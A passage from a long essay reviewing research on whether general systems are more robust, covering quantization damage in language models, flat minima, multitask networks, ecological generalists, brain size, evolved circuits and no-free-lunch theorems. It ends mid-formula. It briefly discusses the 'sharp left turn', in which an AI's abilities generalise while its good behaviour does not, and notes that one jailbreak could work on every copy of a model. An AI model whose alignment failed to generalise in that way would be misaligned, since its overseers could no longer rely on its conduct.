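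Something similar happened to OLMo-1B when developers trained it further to follow instructions. The version first trained on 3 trillion tokens started out better than an earlier version trained on 2.3 trillion, but after the instruction training it was over 2% worse on several benchmarks. Springer and colleagues didn't see this in a model with 7 billion weights trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That model had trained on only about 430 tokens per weight, against more than 2,000 for OLMo-1B, so it might show the same problem with more training.

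Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, found a similar pattern with rounded weights. They fitted this formula to the results of their training runs:

extra loss from rounding = C × (Dᵃ / Nᵇ) × e^(−P/c)

D is the number of training tokens, N the number of weights and P the number of bits per weight. C, a, b and c are constants. Since a and b are similar, doubling both the data and the size leaves the damage roughly unchanged, but doubling only the data increases it. Past a certain point, further training makes the rounded model worse even as the original keeps improving. Kumar and colleagues suggest that longer training packs more information into each weight, so changing it does more harm. *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) also found more damage in smaller models and in models trained for longer.

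Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) argue in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* that the learning rate is to blame, rather than the amount of data. The *learning rate* is the size of the steps by which training changes the weights, and developers usually reduce it towards the end. In SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, rounding damage stayed nearly constant for about 10 trillion tokens while the learning rate was constant, then rose sharply as the rate fell.

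They also trained models with 160 million weights on 10 to 100 billion tokens, and rounding did similar damage to all of them once the learning rate had fallen. When they repeated Kumar and colleagues' experiments but reduced the learning rate on a different schedule, the damage grew more slowly with additional training data in one size of model and did not grow in another. Springer's small models were trained on the same kind of schedule as Kumar's, so the objection may apply to them too.

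Both sides agree that a model of fixed size can become more capable and more fragile at the same time. During the final stage of SmolLM3's training, its predictions improved while its tolerance of rounding fell.

### Flat minima

One long-standing theory suggests that skill and tolerance of damage should go together. Training lowers a network's *loss*, a measure of its errors, until it reaches a minimum, where small changes to the weights no longer help. A minimum is *flat* if small changes barely raise the loss, and *sharp* if they raise it steeply. Close to a minimum:

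rise in loss ≈ ½ × curvature × (change in weights)²

At a minimum of the loss, changing a weight by 0.1 raises the loss by 0.02 if the curvature is 4 and by 2 if it is 400. In 1997 Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber argued that networks at flat minima, where the curvature is low, do better on new data. If they were right, flatness would help a network handle both new data and noise in its weights.

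In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017), Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues objected that rescaling a network can change its measured flatness without changing its behaviour. For example, a network meant to return its input unchanged might multiply it by a and then by b. It works perfectly with a = b = 1, and also with a = 100 and b = 0.01. If the loss is (ab − 1)², the greatest curvature is 2(a² + b²), which is 4 for the first version and about 20,000 for the second. Adding 0.01 to b makes the first version multiply its input by 1.01 and the second multiply it by 2. The layers of many large networks can be rescaled in the same way.

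This problem also affects noise tests, because noise of a fixed size can harm one network much more than another that behaves identically. Deleting weights avoids the problem, since setting b to zero ruins both versions of the tiny network equally.

*Towards Theoretically Understanding Why SGD Generalizes Better Than ADAM in Deep Learning* (2020) replies that rescaling can't make every sharp minimum flat, since it doesn't change the ratios between curvatures within a layer. However, *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* (Wen, Li and Ma, 2023) found two-layer networks that did badly on new data even at the flattest possible minima.

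The flatness of the minimum a network reaches in training may predict how well it tolerates damage better than it predicts the network's skill. In experiments by Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues, curvature and the damage from rounding the weights both rose when the learning rate fell. Higher learning rates led to flatter minima and less damage, as did averaging the weights from several points in training.

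### More tasks in a network of the same size

Most of these experiments vary a network's size or the length of its training. *Multitasking Models are Robust to Structural Failure* (Daras, Gkalitsiou and colleagues, 2022) instead varied the number of tasks while keeping the design and the amount of training data the same. The researchers trained one GPT-2 model on English Wikipedia and another on a mixture of English and Greek, then deleted attention weights at random. The bilingual model was slightly worse at first, but declined more slowly and overtook the English model once the damage was severe. The same happened when they added noise or deleted the smallest weights.

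They explain the effect with a simple network in which all the tasks share one internal representation:

average error with noise = average error without noise + R × σ²

Here σ² is the variance of the noise and R is the rate at which error grows with σ². Suppose the shared representation is a single number. With two unrelated tasks, the error without noise is 0.5 and R is 1/2. With three, the error without noise is 0.67 and R is 1/3. Because noise adds less to its error, the three-task network does better once there is enough noise. If the tasks are copies of one another, R stays at 1 however many there are. Unrelated tasks help because none of them can rely heavily on the shared number, so an error in it does less harm to each.

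The broader network in this example is more robust but less skilled, a trade-off that isn't always necessary. Daras and colleagues also tested networks that sorted digits, photographs or newsgroup posts into pairs of categories, such as cats and dogs. Before noise was added, networks with more tasks were about as accurate as those with fewer. They also tolerated noise better, although the noise affected only the final shared layer.

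This is some of the most direct evidence that breadth itself makes a network more robust. But the two models in the language experiment differed in more than the number of languages they were trained on. Both started from an existing English GPT-2. The bilingual model then had to adapt to a new vocabulary and a second language, and its perplexity on English film reviews was 76, against 36 for GPT-2. The English model just got more training in English. In the experiments by Springer and colleagues, longer training alone made a model more sensitive to noise, so the English model may have been unusually fragile.

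## Does evolution show that generalists withstand change better?

Over billions of years, living things have faced more kinds of change than any laboratory could reproduce, so biology is an obvious place to look for evidence on three separate claims. The first is that generalist species, which use many foods or habitats, survive change better than specialists. The second is that flexible learners survive change better, and researchers usually treat a large brain as a sign of flexible learning. The third is that evolution in varied conditions produces organisms that also cope with new ones. Evidence for one claim may have little bearing on the others. For example, a cockroach is a generalist with a tiny brain, while an orangutan has a large brain but lives only in the forests of two islands.

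### Species with broad and narrow needs

A species' *niche* is the set of conditions and resources it needs. The generalist-specialist hypothesis, which *Differentiation of ecological niche patterns between sympatric lemurs in northwestern Madagascar* (2026) applies to lemurs, holds that species with broad niches (generalists) are more likely to tolerate change than species with narrow ones (specialists). Clavel and colleagues (2011), in *Worldwide decline of specialist species*, reviewed ten years of research that found generalists replacing specialists in many settings, and concluded that niche theory predicts this. *Open border ecosystems* (2025) describes the same replacement even where the number of local species is steady or rising. However, *Limited impacts of extensive human land use* (2015) reports only limited replacement of this kind among plants in northern forests.

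Colles, Liow and Prinzing (2009), in *Are specialists at risk under environmental change?*, compared three bodies of research. Ecologists had followed living species, mostly over decades. Palaeontologists had measured how long fossil groups lasted. Other biologists had used family trees of living species to work out whether their ancestors were specialists. Many of the studies had known biases, such as inferring an extinct animal's diet from its shape. Among the few without the main biases, these shares found specialists at a disadvantage:

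| Evidence | Typical time span | Studies in which specialists did worse |
|---|---|---|
| Living species | About 100 years | 73% |
| Fossils | 100,000 to 100 million years | 45% |
| Family trees | 1 million to 100 million years | 43% |

The percentages count studies, so they don't indicate how large the disadvantage was.

Specialists may do better over long periods because their descendants can change. One group of butterflies began as specialists on particular plants, and some of its later species became generalists. The plant *Dalechampia* relied on specialised pollinators in Africa, but began using a wider range of insects after it reached Madagascar, where those pollinators were missing. In both cases the lineage survived by becoming less specialised. That takes many generations, so it doesn't help an individual whose food has just disappeared.

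Sampling can also make the link between breadth and survival look stronger than it is. Ecologists often judge a species' breadth by the number of habitats where they have seen it. A rare species seen only twice can't appear to use more than two habitats, even if it could live in ten. Rare species are also more likely to die out. Colles and colleagues found that many studies of living species didn't correct for this bias.

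A species can also become more general when its population grows. *When species become generalists* reports that 34 bird species, 36% of those studied, used a broader range of habitats in years when they were more numerous, while only one became more specialised. Crowding may push some birds into places they would otherwise avoid. Sullivan, Newson and Pearce-Higgins found that UK bird communities were becoming less specialised partly because the most generalist species had increased strongly. A community could become less specialised in this way even if no specialist declined.

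A generalist species may also consist of specialised individuals. Suppose half the birds in a species eat only seeds and the other half only insects. If the seeds fail, the seed-eaters starve but the species survives. As Colles and colleagues point out, such a species gets the efficiency of specialisation and can still shift between foods. Its survival doesn't show that any single bird is both general and robust.

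### Big brains and new places

The *cognitive buffer hypothesis* holds that large brains protect animals from change by helping them learn new behaviour quickly. Perhaps the best test comes from birds that people released outside their native range. Records of these introductions include failures, whereas people notice most invasions by other animals only if they succeed. In *Big brains, enhanced cognition, and response of birds to novel environments* (2005), Sol, Duncan and colleagues used records of more than 600 introductions. Species with larger brains for their body size were more likely to establish themselves. They also tended to invent new feeding behaviours more often, and the researchers found evidence that this helped them succeed.

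Other studies of birds had similar results. *Big-brained birds survive better in nature* compared 220 species and found lower adult death rates in those with larger brains. In *Environmental variation and the evolution of large brains in birds*, Sayol, Maspons and colleagues (2016) used satellite data to estimate how much the productivity of the surroundings varied for over 1,200 species. Species in more variable places tended to have larger brains. Insects may show a similar effect, since *Brain size predicts bees' tolerance to urban environments* (2023) reports that bees with larger brains cope better with cities.

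It's less clear whether birds evolved big brains before or after moving into variable environments. Sayol and colleagues reconstructed the birds' history and found it consistent with brains growing after species moved into more seasonal regions. But Birding Wire reported that the biologists Carlos Botero and Trevor Fristoe found that species that already had big brains were more likely to colonise variable environments. If so, large brains may help birds survive change, but a changeable environment needn't have produced them. This weakens the case that varied conditions create robust organisms, but doesn't affect the claim that flexible learners withstand change better.

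A large brain is also only one way to cope with change. *Alternative ecological strategies lead to avian brain size bimodality in variable habitats* (2019) notes that large-brained birds keep steadier populations when conditions vary, but that grouse live year-round in harsh, changeable places without especially large brains.

Mammals show how a trait that helps an individual can still endanger its species. Gonzalez-Voyer, González-Suárez and colleagues (2016), in *Larger brain size indirectly increases vulnerability to extinction in mammals*, compared 474 species, allowing for body size and shared ancestry. They used *path analysis*, which separates the direct link between two traits from links that run through other traits. The strength of an indirect link is the product of its steps:

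indirect effect of brain size = effect of brain size on weaning age × effect of weaning age on risk

To use invented numbers, if each extra unit of brain size raised weaning age by 0.5 units, and each extra unit of weaning age raised the risk by 0.2, then the indirect effect of brain size on the risk would be 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.

Across all the species, brain size had no direct effect on extinction risk. But mammals with larger brains had longer pregnancies and weaned their young later, and both traits were associated with higher risk. A species that reproduces slowly takes longer to replace the animals it loses. The same pattern appeared in the 228 species that people hunt or otherwise exploit. Among 40 species threatened by habitat loss but not by hunting, none of the traits had a significant effect, though the group may have been too small for an effect to show. In primates, larger brains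 were associated with higher risk even after the researchers accounted for slow reproduction.

Birds may escape this drawback because other adults often help the mother raise her young. An earlier study that Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues cite found no extra risk of extinction for large-brained birds. The drawback has little bearing on AI, because computer programs don't become pregnant. But because of it, a species can die out even though its members handle new situations quite well, so survival is a poor measure of that ability.

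The effect of brain size also seems to have changed over time. UT Austin's *A Big Brain Was a Good Thing for Ancient Carnivores* describes work by the ecologist Eric Abelson on carnivores over the past 40 million years. Most species with brains twice as large tended to have considerably lower odds of extinction, although brain size made little difference to the largest 10%. Abelson had earlier found that living mammals with larger brains are more likely to be endangered. His explanation is that people have completely changed what drives species extinct. If that's right, a trait that protected animals through millions of years of natural change did not protect them from a new kind of threat.

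### Tolerating mutations

*Mutational robustness* is how much an organism's traits stay the same when its genes mutate. It can conflict with performance, as can a network's tolerance of noise in its weights.

Wilke, Wang and colleagues showed this in 2001 with *digital organisms*, small computer programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete for processing time. From each of 40 ancestors, they evolved two populations, one at four times the mutation rate of the other. In 12 of the 40 pairs, the organism that came to dominate at the low mutation rate copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as the one that came to dominate at the high rate. When the two organisms in each of these 12 pairs competed, the faster one won at low mutation rates, but the slower one won in every pair once the rate was high enough.

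A simplified formula explains the switch:

growth = copying speed × e^(−Us)

An organism's growth rate is its speed times e^(−Us), the share of copies that survive, where U is the average number of mutations per copy and s is the share of mutations that are fatal. Suppose a fast organism has a speed of 1.5 and dies from 90% of mutations, while a slow one has a speed of 1 and dies from 50%. At half a mutation per copy, the fast organism grows at 0.96 and the slow one at 0.78. At two mutations per copy, the slow organism grows faster, at 0.37 compared with 0.25. The researchers called this "survival of the flattest" because most mutations to the slower organism made little difference, just as small changes to a neural network's weights have little effect on its loss at a flat minimum.

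The slower organisms weren't more general than the faster ones. They tolerated mutations because their ancestors had lived with more of them, and their tolerance came with slower copying.

The evolutionary biologist Andreas Wagner argued in *Robustness and evolvability: a paradox resolved* (2008) that a population can still adapt well when mutations hardly affect its members. A single such organism, he argued, adapts poorly because it produces few new traits for natural selection to work on. Wagner studied RNA, a chain of four kinds of chemical unit that folds into a shape. Many different sequences of these units fold into the same shape. Such sequences form a *neutral network* if a series of single mutations can turn any one of them into any other without ever changing the shape.

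An RNA sequence of 30 units has 90 possible single mutations, since each unit can change into three others. If 60 of them preserve the molecule's shape, only 30 can produce a new one. A more fragile sequence might have 70 mutations that produce new shapes. But a population of the more robust sequence can drift without harm across its neutral network, the connected set of sequences with the same shape, and different mutations are possible from each sequence it reaches. If its members are spread over 100 sequences, together they may be one mutation away from up to 3,000 new shapes. Wagner found that RNA shapes with larger neutral networks did give populations access to a greater variety of new shapes.

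Draghi, Parsons and colleagues (2010) showed in *Mutational robustness can facilitate adaptation* that robustness to mutation can either speed up or slow down adaptation, depending on population size, the mutation rate and which traits mutations can produce. When it helps, the ability to innovate comes from the genetic variety hidden in the population, which a population of identical copies would lack even if it were robust.

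### Goals that change during evolution

In a changing environment, the traits that help an organism survive also change. Kashtan and Alon (2005) simulated this in *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs* by evolving electronic circuits built from simple logic gates. In each generation, the circuits that gave correct outputs most often were more likely to leave copies, with mutations in their wiring.

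The circuits had four inputs, X, Y, Z and W, each of which was 0 or 1. Both goals required the circuit to compare X with Y and Z with W. One goal was to output 1 if both pairs differed, and the other was to output 1 if at least one pair differed. In some runs the goal stayed the same, and in others it switched every 20 generations.

Under a fixed goal, the circuits usually evolved to have no clear parts. Under the switching goals, they became *modular*, with one part for each comparison and another that combined the results. A few mutations to the combining part were enough to meet the other goal, so the circuits adapted within a few generations of each switch. This happened only when the goals shared sub-problems.

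In *Facilitated Variation*, Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2008) then tested the circuits on goals that were new to them. They also evolved RNA molecules towards target shapes made from a common set of parts. In both cases, populations that had evolved under varying goals adapted quickly to new combinations of familiar sub-goals. They also adapted quickly when one sub-goal was entirely new, and faster than populations that had evolved under a fixed goal.

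This supports a version of the claim that varied conditions prepare organisms for new ones, although no individual circuit handled the change. Kashtan and Alon's two goals require the same output for only 8 of the 16 possible inputs, so a circuit that is perfect before a switch gets half of its outputs wrong immediately afterwards, which is no better than guessing. The varied history instead helped the circuit's descendants recover faster. The XLand agent's gains from a little extra training were of the same kind.

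The kind of variety also mattered. Modular circuits suited the new goals because those goals were mostly built from parts of earlier ones. If a new goal had nothing in common with the earlier ones, we would have no reason to expect a history of varied goals to help.

### A robot with a broken leg

An evolved program can also adapt during its own lifetime. In *Discovering Adaptable Symbolic Algorithms from Scratch*, Kelly, Park and colleagues (2023) evolved short programs to control a simulated four-legged robot. Evolution built each program from basic mathematical operations and determined both its structure and its numbers. At a random moment, all the motors in one of the robot's legs stopped working. No sensor reported the failure, so the program had to detect it from how the robot moved.

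The best program kept the robot from falling whichever leg failed, although the robot made little progress when the front left leg failed. The researchers compared the program with two neural networks. The one without memory coped only with the loss of the back right leg. Under the one with memory, the robot fell whenever any leg failed.

The program was also smaller, with 608 adjustable numbers, while the networks had at least 2,592 and 9,216. It combined the robot's 37 sensor readings into a single number and compared this with two thresholds that rose and fell in a regular rhythm. The results of these comparisons followed a repeating pattern while the robot walked normally, but a broken leg disrupted the pattern. The researchers suspect that this disruption triggers the change in behaviour.

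This result is weaker evidence for evolution than it seems. Legs had broken throughout the program's evolution and during the networks' training, so a broken leg wasn't new to any of them. The researchers needed 20 runs to find a program this good. They trained the networks with a form of random search after a more common method had done much worse, and a better method might have produced a better network.

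The researchers repeated the comparison on a simpler task, balancing a pole on a moving cart while the track tilted, the motor changed strength or the joint became stiffer. The evolved programs did better than the neural networks when the changes were sudden, but the best neural network did at least as well when the changes were gradual. Programs and networks trained only under constant conditions failed to adapt to either kind of change.

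One preliminary experiment did test programs on changes they hadn't met during evolution. The researchers kept the cart's physics constant while the programs evolved, but hid the positions of the cart and pole and added changing noise to the motor. The programs averaged at least 700 out of 1,000 points on each of the gradual changes, while a neural network trained in the same way didn't cope with all of them. The researchers think that programs with unreliable sensors and motors have to track how the cart responds, which would also help when the physics changes. If this holds up, learning to cope with one kind of difficulty can prepare a system for another.

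### Diversify and filter

Even in that experiment, researchers chose which difficulties would be useful practice. Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* that machine learning relies too heavily on such choices. They call its usual strategy *anticipate-and-train*. Developers collect a wide range of problems, add variations they think might matter, train one system on all of them, and then release it into a world that keeps changing. Akkaya and colleagues trained their robot hand this way, choosing which properties of the simulation would vary.

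According to Lehman and colleagues, the problem is *Knightian uncertainty*. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can put odds on what might happen, from uncertainty, where they can't. The economists John Kay and Mervyn King give the invention of the wheel as an example. Nobody could have estimated its probability beforehand, because anyone who could describe the event would already have invented the wheel.

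Some economists reject the distinction. Milton Friedman argued that we can treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event. Lehman and colleagues reply that this blames people for failing to conceive of things nobody could have foreseen. They also argue that some policies are better than others even when nobody can state the odds. An airliner that carries extra fuel is slightly less efficient on a normal flight but can handle many kinds of emergency. Leaving out that fuel would make the airliner more like the tuned forest in the theory of highly optimised tolerance.

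They describe evolution as *diversify-and-filter*, in contrast to anticipate-and-train. Mutation and reproduction keep producing varied organisms, each in effect a bet on how to survive. Organisms also create new problems for one another. When trees grow taller, for example, the animals that feed on them need a new way to reach the leaves. Lineages that can't cope die out, and this filtering never stops. Trilobites survived for more than 200 million years, then went extinct partly because better-adapted predators, such as early jawed fish, had appeared. Evolution can also alter any part of an organism, including how it learns.

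Most reinforcement learning does have a time limit, because it gives later rewards less weight. A reward t steps away counts for γᵗ of its full value, where γ is slightly less than 1. If γ is 0.99, a disaster 1,000 steps away has about 0.004% of the weight of one now, so the agent has almost no reason to avoid it.

Lehman and colleagues' main example of robustness is the zebra mussel, which travelled from Europe to the Great Lakes of North America in ships' ballast tanks in the late 1980s. It spread quickly, displaced native species and clogged water pipes, although its ancestors had never lived there. Lehman and colleagues compare this with sending a self-driving car to Britain after training it only in the United States. Like the car, the mussel had to cope with a new environment without first adapting to it.

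But the zebra mussel is hardly an example of general intelligence, and some of the other examples also suggest that robustness can come from simplicity. Toads try to eat small moving things and avoid large ones. Mice fear open spaces, and a mouse that rarely goes where predators can see it doesn't need to recognise a new one. These rules work in many unforeseen situations because they depend on few details, and the animals that follow them don't need to be general.

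Caution also differs from generalisation. In another example from Lehman and colleagues, an agent has learned to judge whether a mushroom is safe by the size and thickness of its cap. It then finds an unknown kind whose cap measurements fall among those of the edible ones. A neural network would probably extend the pattern and eat it. The sensible response is to leave it alone, because an unfamiliar mushroom could be deadly. A more capable network might judge familiar mushrooms better without becoming any more careful about unfamiliar ones.

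Lehman and colleagues accept that large language models challenge their argument. These models are useful in many situations that nobody planned for, even though their developers mostly try to anticipate situations and train for them. Lehman and colleagues attribute this to training data so broad that most situations resemble something in it. They add that models may be able to reason about Knightian uncertainty because it is discussed in their training data, but they doubt that reasoning alone is enough. So the disagreement is partly about how often situations arise that are new even to a model trained on most of the internet.

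### Survivors and populations

Zebra mussels are a biased sample, because people notice the animals that take over a lake and miss most of those that arrive and die. If 1,000 unremarkable species each had a 1% chance of spreading in a new region, about ten would succeed, and all ten might look robust. The mussels may also have faced less change than it seems, because the Great Lakes contain cool fresh water like their home range, and invaders often leave their predators and parasites behind. Sol and colleagues' bird study avoids much of the selection bias because it includes failed introductions.

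The same problem affects lineages that have survived for millions of years. Suppose 1,000 lineages face five disasters. A tenth of them are robust and have an 80% chance of surviving each disaster, while the rest have a 50% chance. At the end, about 33 robust lineages and 28 ordinary ones remain. The robust share has risen from 10% to 54%, but nearly half of the survivors were just lucky. A long history of survival is therefore evidence of robustness, though weaker than it looks. It is also evidence only about the kinds of disaster that have already happened, which is why the trilobites could die out despite having such a history.

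A population can also be robust when none of its members is. Many desert plants produce seeds that don't all sprout in the same year. Suppose each seed that sprouts leaves ten seeds in a wet year and none in a dry one, and that wet and dry years alternate. If every seed sprouts at once, the population dies out in the first dry year. If half the seeds wait each year, the population grows to 5.5 times its size in a wet year and shrinks by half in a dry one, so it grows by a factor of 2.75 every two years. The population survives because some seeds are still waiting when a dry year comes, even though no seedling is any better at surviving drought.

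AI developers, by contrast, usually release many copies of one trained system. Lehman and colleagues warn that hundreds of self-driving cars with the same policy could all fail on the same day in the same rare weather, and that one jailbreak could work on every copy of a language model. Even if each copy is as robust as a typical animal, the copies together lack the protection of a varied population.

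### Is evolution a good guide to AI training?

Some AI researchers think that people draw too many conclusions about AI from evolution. Steven Byrnes, who studies AI designs modelled on the brain, argued this in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021). Evolution found the brain's learning algorithm through a slow search, and each animal then uses that algorithm to learn during its lifetime. Byrnes expects programmers to write the learning algorithm for advanced AI themselves, as they have for most successful systems. He argues that an automated search would take too much computation, because each candidate would need long training before it could be judged. On this view, a genome corresponds to a program's source code, and training corresponds to one animal's lifetime of learning.

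Pope, who proposed that gradient descent merges shallow circuits into general ones, makes a related objection in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). The "sharp left turn" is a hypothetical point at which an AI system's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas but its good behaviour doesn't. People who expect it often point to humans, whose abilities grew very quickly after a long period of slow evolution. Pope thinks this happened for a reason that doesn't apply to AI. Almost everything an animal learned was lost when it died, until humans began to pass on large amounts of knowledge through culture. Gradient descent changes the network itself, so AI training has no similar loss to fix.

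Pope also objects to treating modern people as systems that evolution trained in one environment and then released into another. A person who grows up in a city has been learning from it since birth. Humans' success in places unlike their ancestors' home is therefore mainly evidence that the brain's learning procedure is general. It is much weaker evidence that a brain already trained in one environment would perform as well in another. An adult who moves abroad is a better comparison for a trained network, though even that adult keeps learning after arrival.

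The writer Zvi Mowshowitz replied to Pope in 2023 that AI could undergo a similar jump in a different way, even if it can't happen the way it did in humans. That is possible, but human history is then only a single example that such a jump can happen, which can't show how likely it is.

Lehman and colleagues' argument largely holds despite these objections, because it depends on how evolution and AI training differ. They argue that machine learning lacks a process that made some animals robust, and don't predict that networks will turn out like animals. Pope's point about learning also applies less to zebra mussels than to people, since the mussels arrived in the Great Lakes with most of their behaviour already fixed.

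Byrnes's comparison of a genome to source code raises a different problem for Lehman and colleagues. If the comparison holds, the counterpart of evolution is the whole field of AI research, which does diversify and filter. Researchers try many designs, and companies drop the ones that fail. Lehman and colleagues acknowledge that machine learning methods develop in a somewhat similar way, except that people choose the changes. AI research has also been filtering designs for much less time. A species may have survived rare disasters over millions of years, but developers often replace a model within months, before it has been exposed to many rare events.

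Researchers could test the proposal by keeping a varied population of agents, exposing it to a long series of problems that nobody chose in advance, and removing the agents that failed. They would then compare the survivors on a new kind of problem with a single agent trained with the same amount of computing power on problems its developers had anticipated. Lehman and colleagues knew of no work that had used this kind of open-ended search to tackle Knightian uncertainty directly.

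## Could there be only one general algorithm in principle?

A varied population of AI systems protects against shared failures only if its members work in different ways. If only one algorithm could produce general intelligence, every sufficiently general system would have to run it, and they might all fail together. Whether there could be only one such algorithm depends partly on what makes two algorithms the same.

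### When are two algorithms the same?

*Insertion sort* takes the items of a list one at a time and puts each in its place among those already sorted, as many people arrange a hand of cards. *Mergesort* splits the list in half, sorts each half in the same way and then merges them. Both turn 3, 1, 4, 2 into 1, 2, 3, 4. Insertion sort first builds 1, 3 and then 1, 3, 4, while mergesort first makes the pairs 1, 3 and 2, 4.

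If identical outputs make two algorithms the same, these are one algorithm. If the steps have to match, they are two. Noson Yanofsky's *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* likewise treats mergesort and quicksort, another sorting method, as different algorithms for the same job. If the code has to match, even renaming a variable creates a new algorithm, and the number of ways to sort a list is endless. If similar performance is enough, the answer depends on what people measure. Insertion sort and mergesort are equally accurate, but they need different numbers of comparisons to sort eight items:

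| Starting order | Insertion sort | Mergesort |
|---|---|---|
| Already sorted | 7 | 12 |
| Reversed | 28 | 12 |
| Worst possible | 28 | 17 |

Suppose insertion sort and mergesort are each given a list of eight items, and a fault stops them after 10 comparisons. Insertion sort can finish if the list is already in order, but mergesort can't. If the limit is 20, mergesort finishes every list, while insertion sort fails on a reversed one. Two algorithms that produce the same outputs under normal conditions can therefore differ in robustness, and which one is more robust can depend on the input.

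In *When are two algorithms the same?*, Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) argue that no single criterion captures what people mean by "the same algorithm". One of their examples is Euclid's method for finding the largest number that divides two others. The version in most textbooks needs three divisions for 48 and 18, while Euclid's own version used repeated subtraction and needs four subtractions. Most mathematicians call both "the Euclidean algorithm", although the steps differ.

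Small changes can also add up to a different algorithm. Blass sorts exam papers by dividing them into small stacks, using insertion sort on each stack and then merging the stacks. This is mergesort if each stack holds one paper, and insertion sort if a single stack holds them all. Few people would say that going from stacks of five to stacks of six creates a new algorithm, yet enough such changes turn mergesort into insertion sort. Blass and colleagues conclude that whether two algorithms are the same depends on what someone wants to do with them.

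The purpose of comparing algorithms here is to predict one system's robustness from another's. If two algorithms counted as the same only when they responded to perturbations in the same way, that prediction would be true by definition. Comparing their internal steps avoids this problem. By that criterion, the "clock" and "pizza" networks that learned modular addition run different algorithms, and whether they are equally robust is a separate question.

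*A metric on programs computing the same function* (Doubrovinski, 2025) replaces the yes-or-no question with a distance between programs. A chain of rewriting rules turns one program into another, and each rule must preserve what every program computes. A chain is as complex as its most complicated rule, and the distance is the complexity of the simplest chain. Doubrovinski proves that programs for the same function can be arbitrarily far apart, and that for any function with infinitely many valid inputs, no computer program can estimate these distances even roughly. Researchers can still compare particular systems, but they can't expect a general method for counting algorithms.

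### Averaged over all problems, no method wins

The *no-free-lunch theorems* seem to rule out a single best learning algorithm. Suppose three objects each have a label, 0 or 1, and a learner sees the first two labels and has to predict the third. One method, "repeat", predicts that the third label will match the second. Another, "switch", predicts that it won't. This table shows which method is right on each of the eight possible problems:

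| First two labels | Third label is 0 | Third label is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | Repeat | Switch |
| 0, 1 | Switch | Repeat |
| 1, 0 | Repeat | Switch |
| 1, 1 | Switch | Repeat |

Each method is right on four problems, as any other method would be, because whatever labels the learner has seen, the third label is 0 in one problem that fits them and 1 in another. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) uses the same counting argument for any number of objects and labels. If there are k possible labels, every prediction about an unseen object is right in exactly 1/k of the problems that fit the data.

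The usual reply is that real problems are not drawn uniformly from all possible ones. According to *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), a learner's performance depends on how well it matches the probabilities of the problems it faces. If 000 and 111 made up 60% of problems and the other six shared the rest equally, "repeat" would be right 73% of the time and "switch" 27%. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) points out that the uniform assumption has strange consequences, such as making a green sky tomorrow just as likely as a blue one after a thousand years of blue skies.

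Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, make a similar point about methods that search for the best solution to a problem. If all problems in a set are equally likely, these methods perform equally well on average only if shuffling the values of the possible solutions always produces another problem in the set. Sets of practical problems rarely meet this condition. For example, neighbouring points in a real landscape usually have similar heights, and shuffling the heights would destroy that pattern.

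Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that real data tends to be simple and that neural networks favour simple patterns. They found that networks designed for images could also compress data from seemingly unrelated fields. One learning method might therefore do well on most of the problems people care about, even though no method does well on all conceivable ones.

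Past success can't prove that simplicity is the right assumption. Ebtekar and colleagues apply the counting argument to a whole series of problems and show that the earlier problems don't rule out any possible next problem. It also isn't obvious what counts as simple. In their example, a function on the numbers 0 to 18 maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. The natural guess is f(x) = x, which maps 0 to 0, but a more complicated formula fits the same data and maps 0 to 9. Preferring f(x) = x requires choosing a measure of simplicity before seeing the data.

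### Predicting with every possible program

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed measuring simplicity by the length of computer programs. *Solomonoff induction* considers every program that could have produced the data so far and gives shorter programs more weight:

weight of a program = 2^(−length in bits)

Suppose the data so far are 0101 and only two programs fit. One is 5 bits long and predicts 0 next. The other is 8 bits long and predicts 1. Their weights are 1/32 and 1/256, so the probability of 0 is 8/9, or about 89%. With more data, programs that predict wrongly drop out. If a program generates the sequence without randomness, the number of wrong predictions is at most a fixed multiple of the length of the shortest such program.

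This looks like a single general algorithm for prediction, but no computer can run it exactly, because some programs run forever without producing more output and no general method can identify them all.

The weights also depend on the *reference machine*, the imaginary computer that runs the programs. On another machine, the program that predicts 0 might take 8 bits and the other 5, and the probability of 0 would fall to 11%. The *invariance theorem* limits this dependence. A universal machine can imitate any other by first reading a translator, so changing the machine adds at most a fixed number of bits to the shortest program for any data. *Realism about the external world* (2026) gives the matching result that the probabilities two machines assign to any data differ by at most a constant factor.

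A fixed number of extra mistakes hardly matters over a very long sequence, but it can matter a great deal over a short one, since a 100-bit translator allows the probabilities to differ by a factor of about 10³⁰. The theorem therefore supports the idea of one general method of prediction only for learners with plenty of data.

Real systems can only approximate this ideal, and approximations may be much less robust. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, consider a learner whose average prediction loss is η bits worse than the ideal. For an environment to which the ideal gives weight w, they prove that the learner's total error is at most, up to a constant factor:

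log₂(1/w) + η/w

The ideal has only the first term. If w is about one in a million and η is 0.001, the first term is 20 and the second is about 1,000. The extra error, averaged over environments according to their weights, is only about η. Li and Teng prove that the second term is sometimes unavoidable. Their proof uses an approximation that predicts normally except after a particular rare opening, when it guesses at random for a long time.

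Even if there is only one ideal algorithm, two systems could approximate it about equally well on average and still fail in completely different rare environments, so their average closeness to the ideal doesn't show that they share weaknesses.

### An optimal agent that never learns

An agent also has to choose actions. In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed to measure an agent's intelligence by its success across all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more:

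intelligence = Σ 2^(−K) × V

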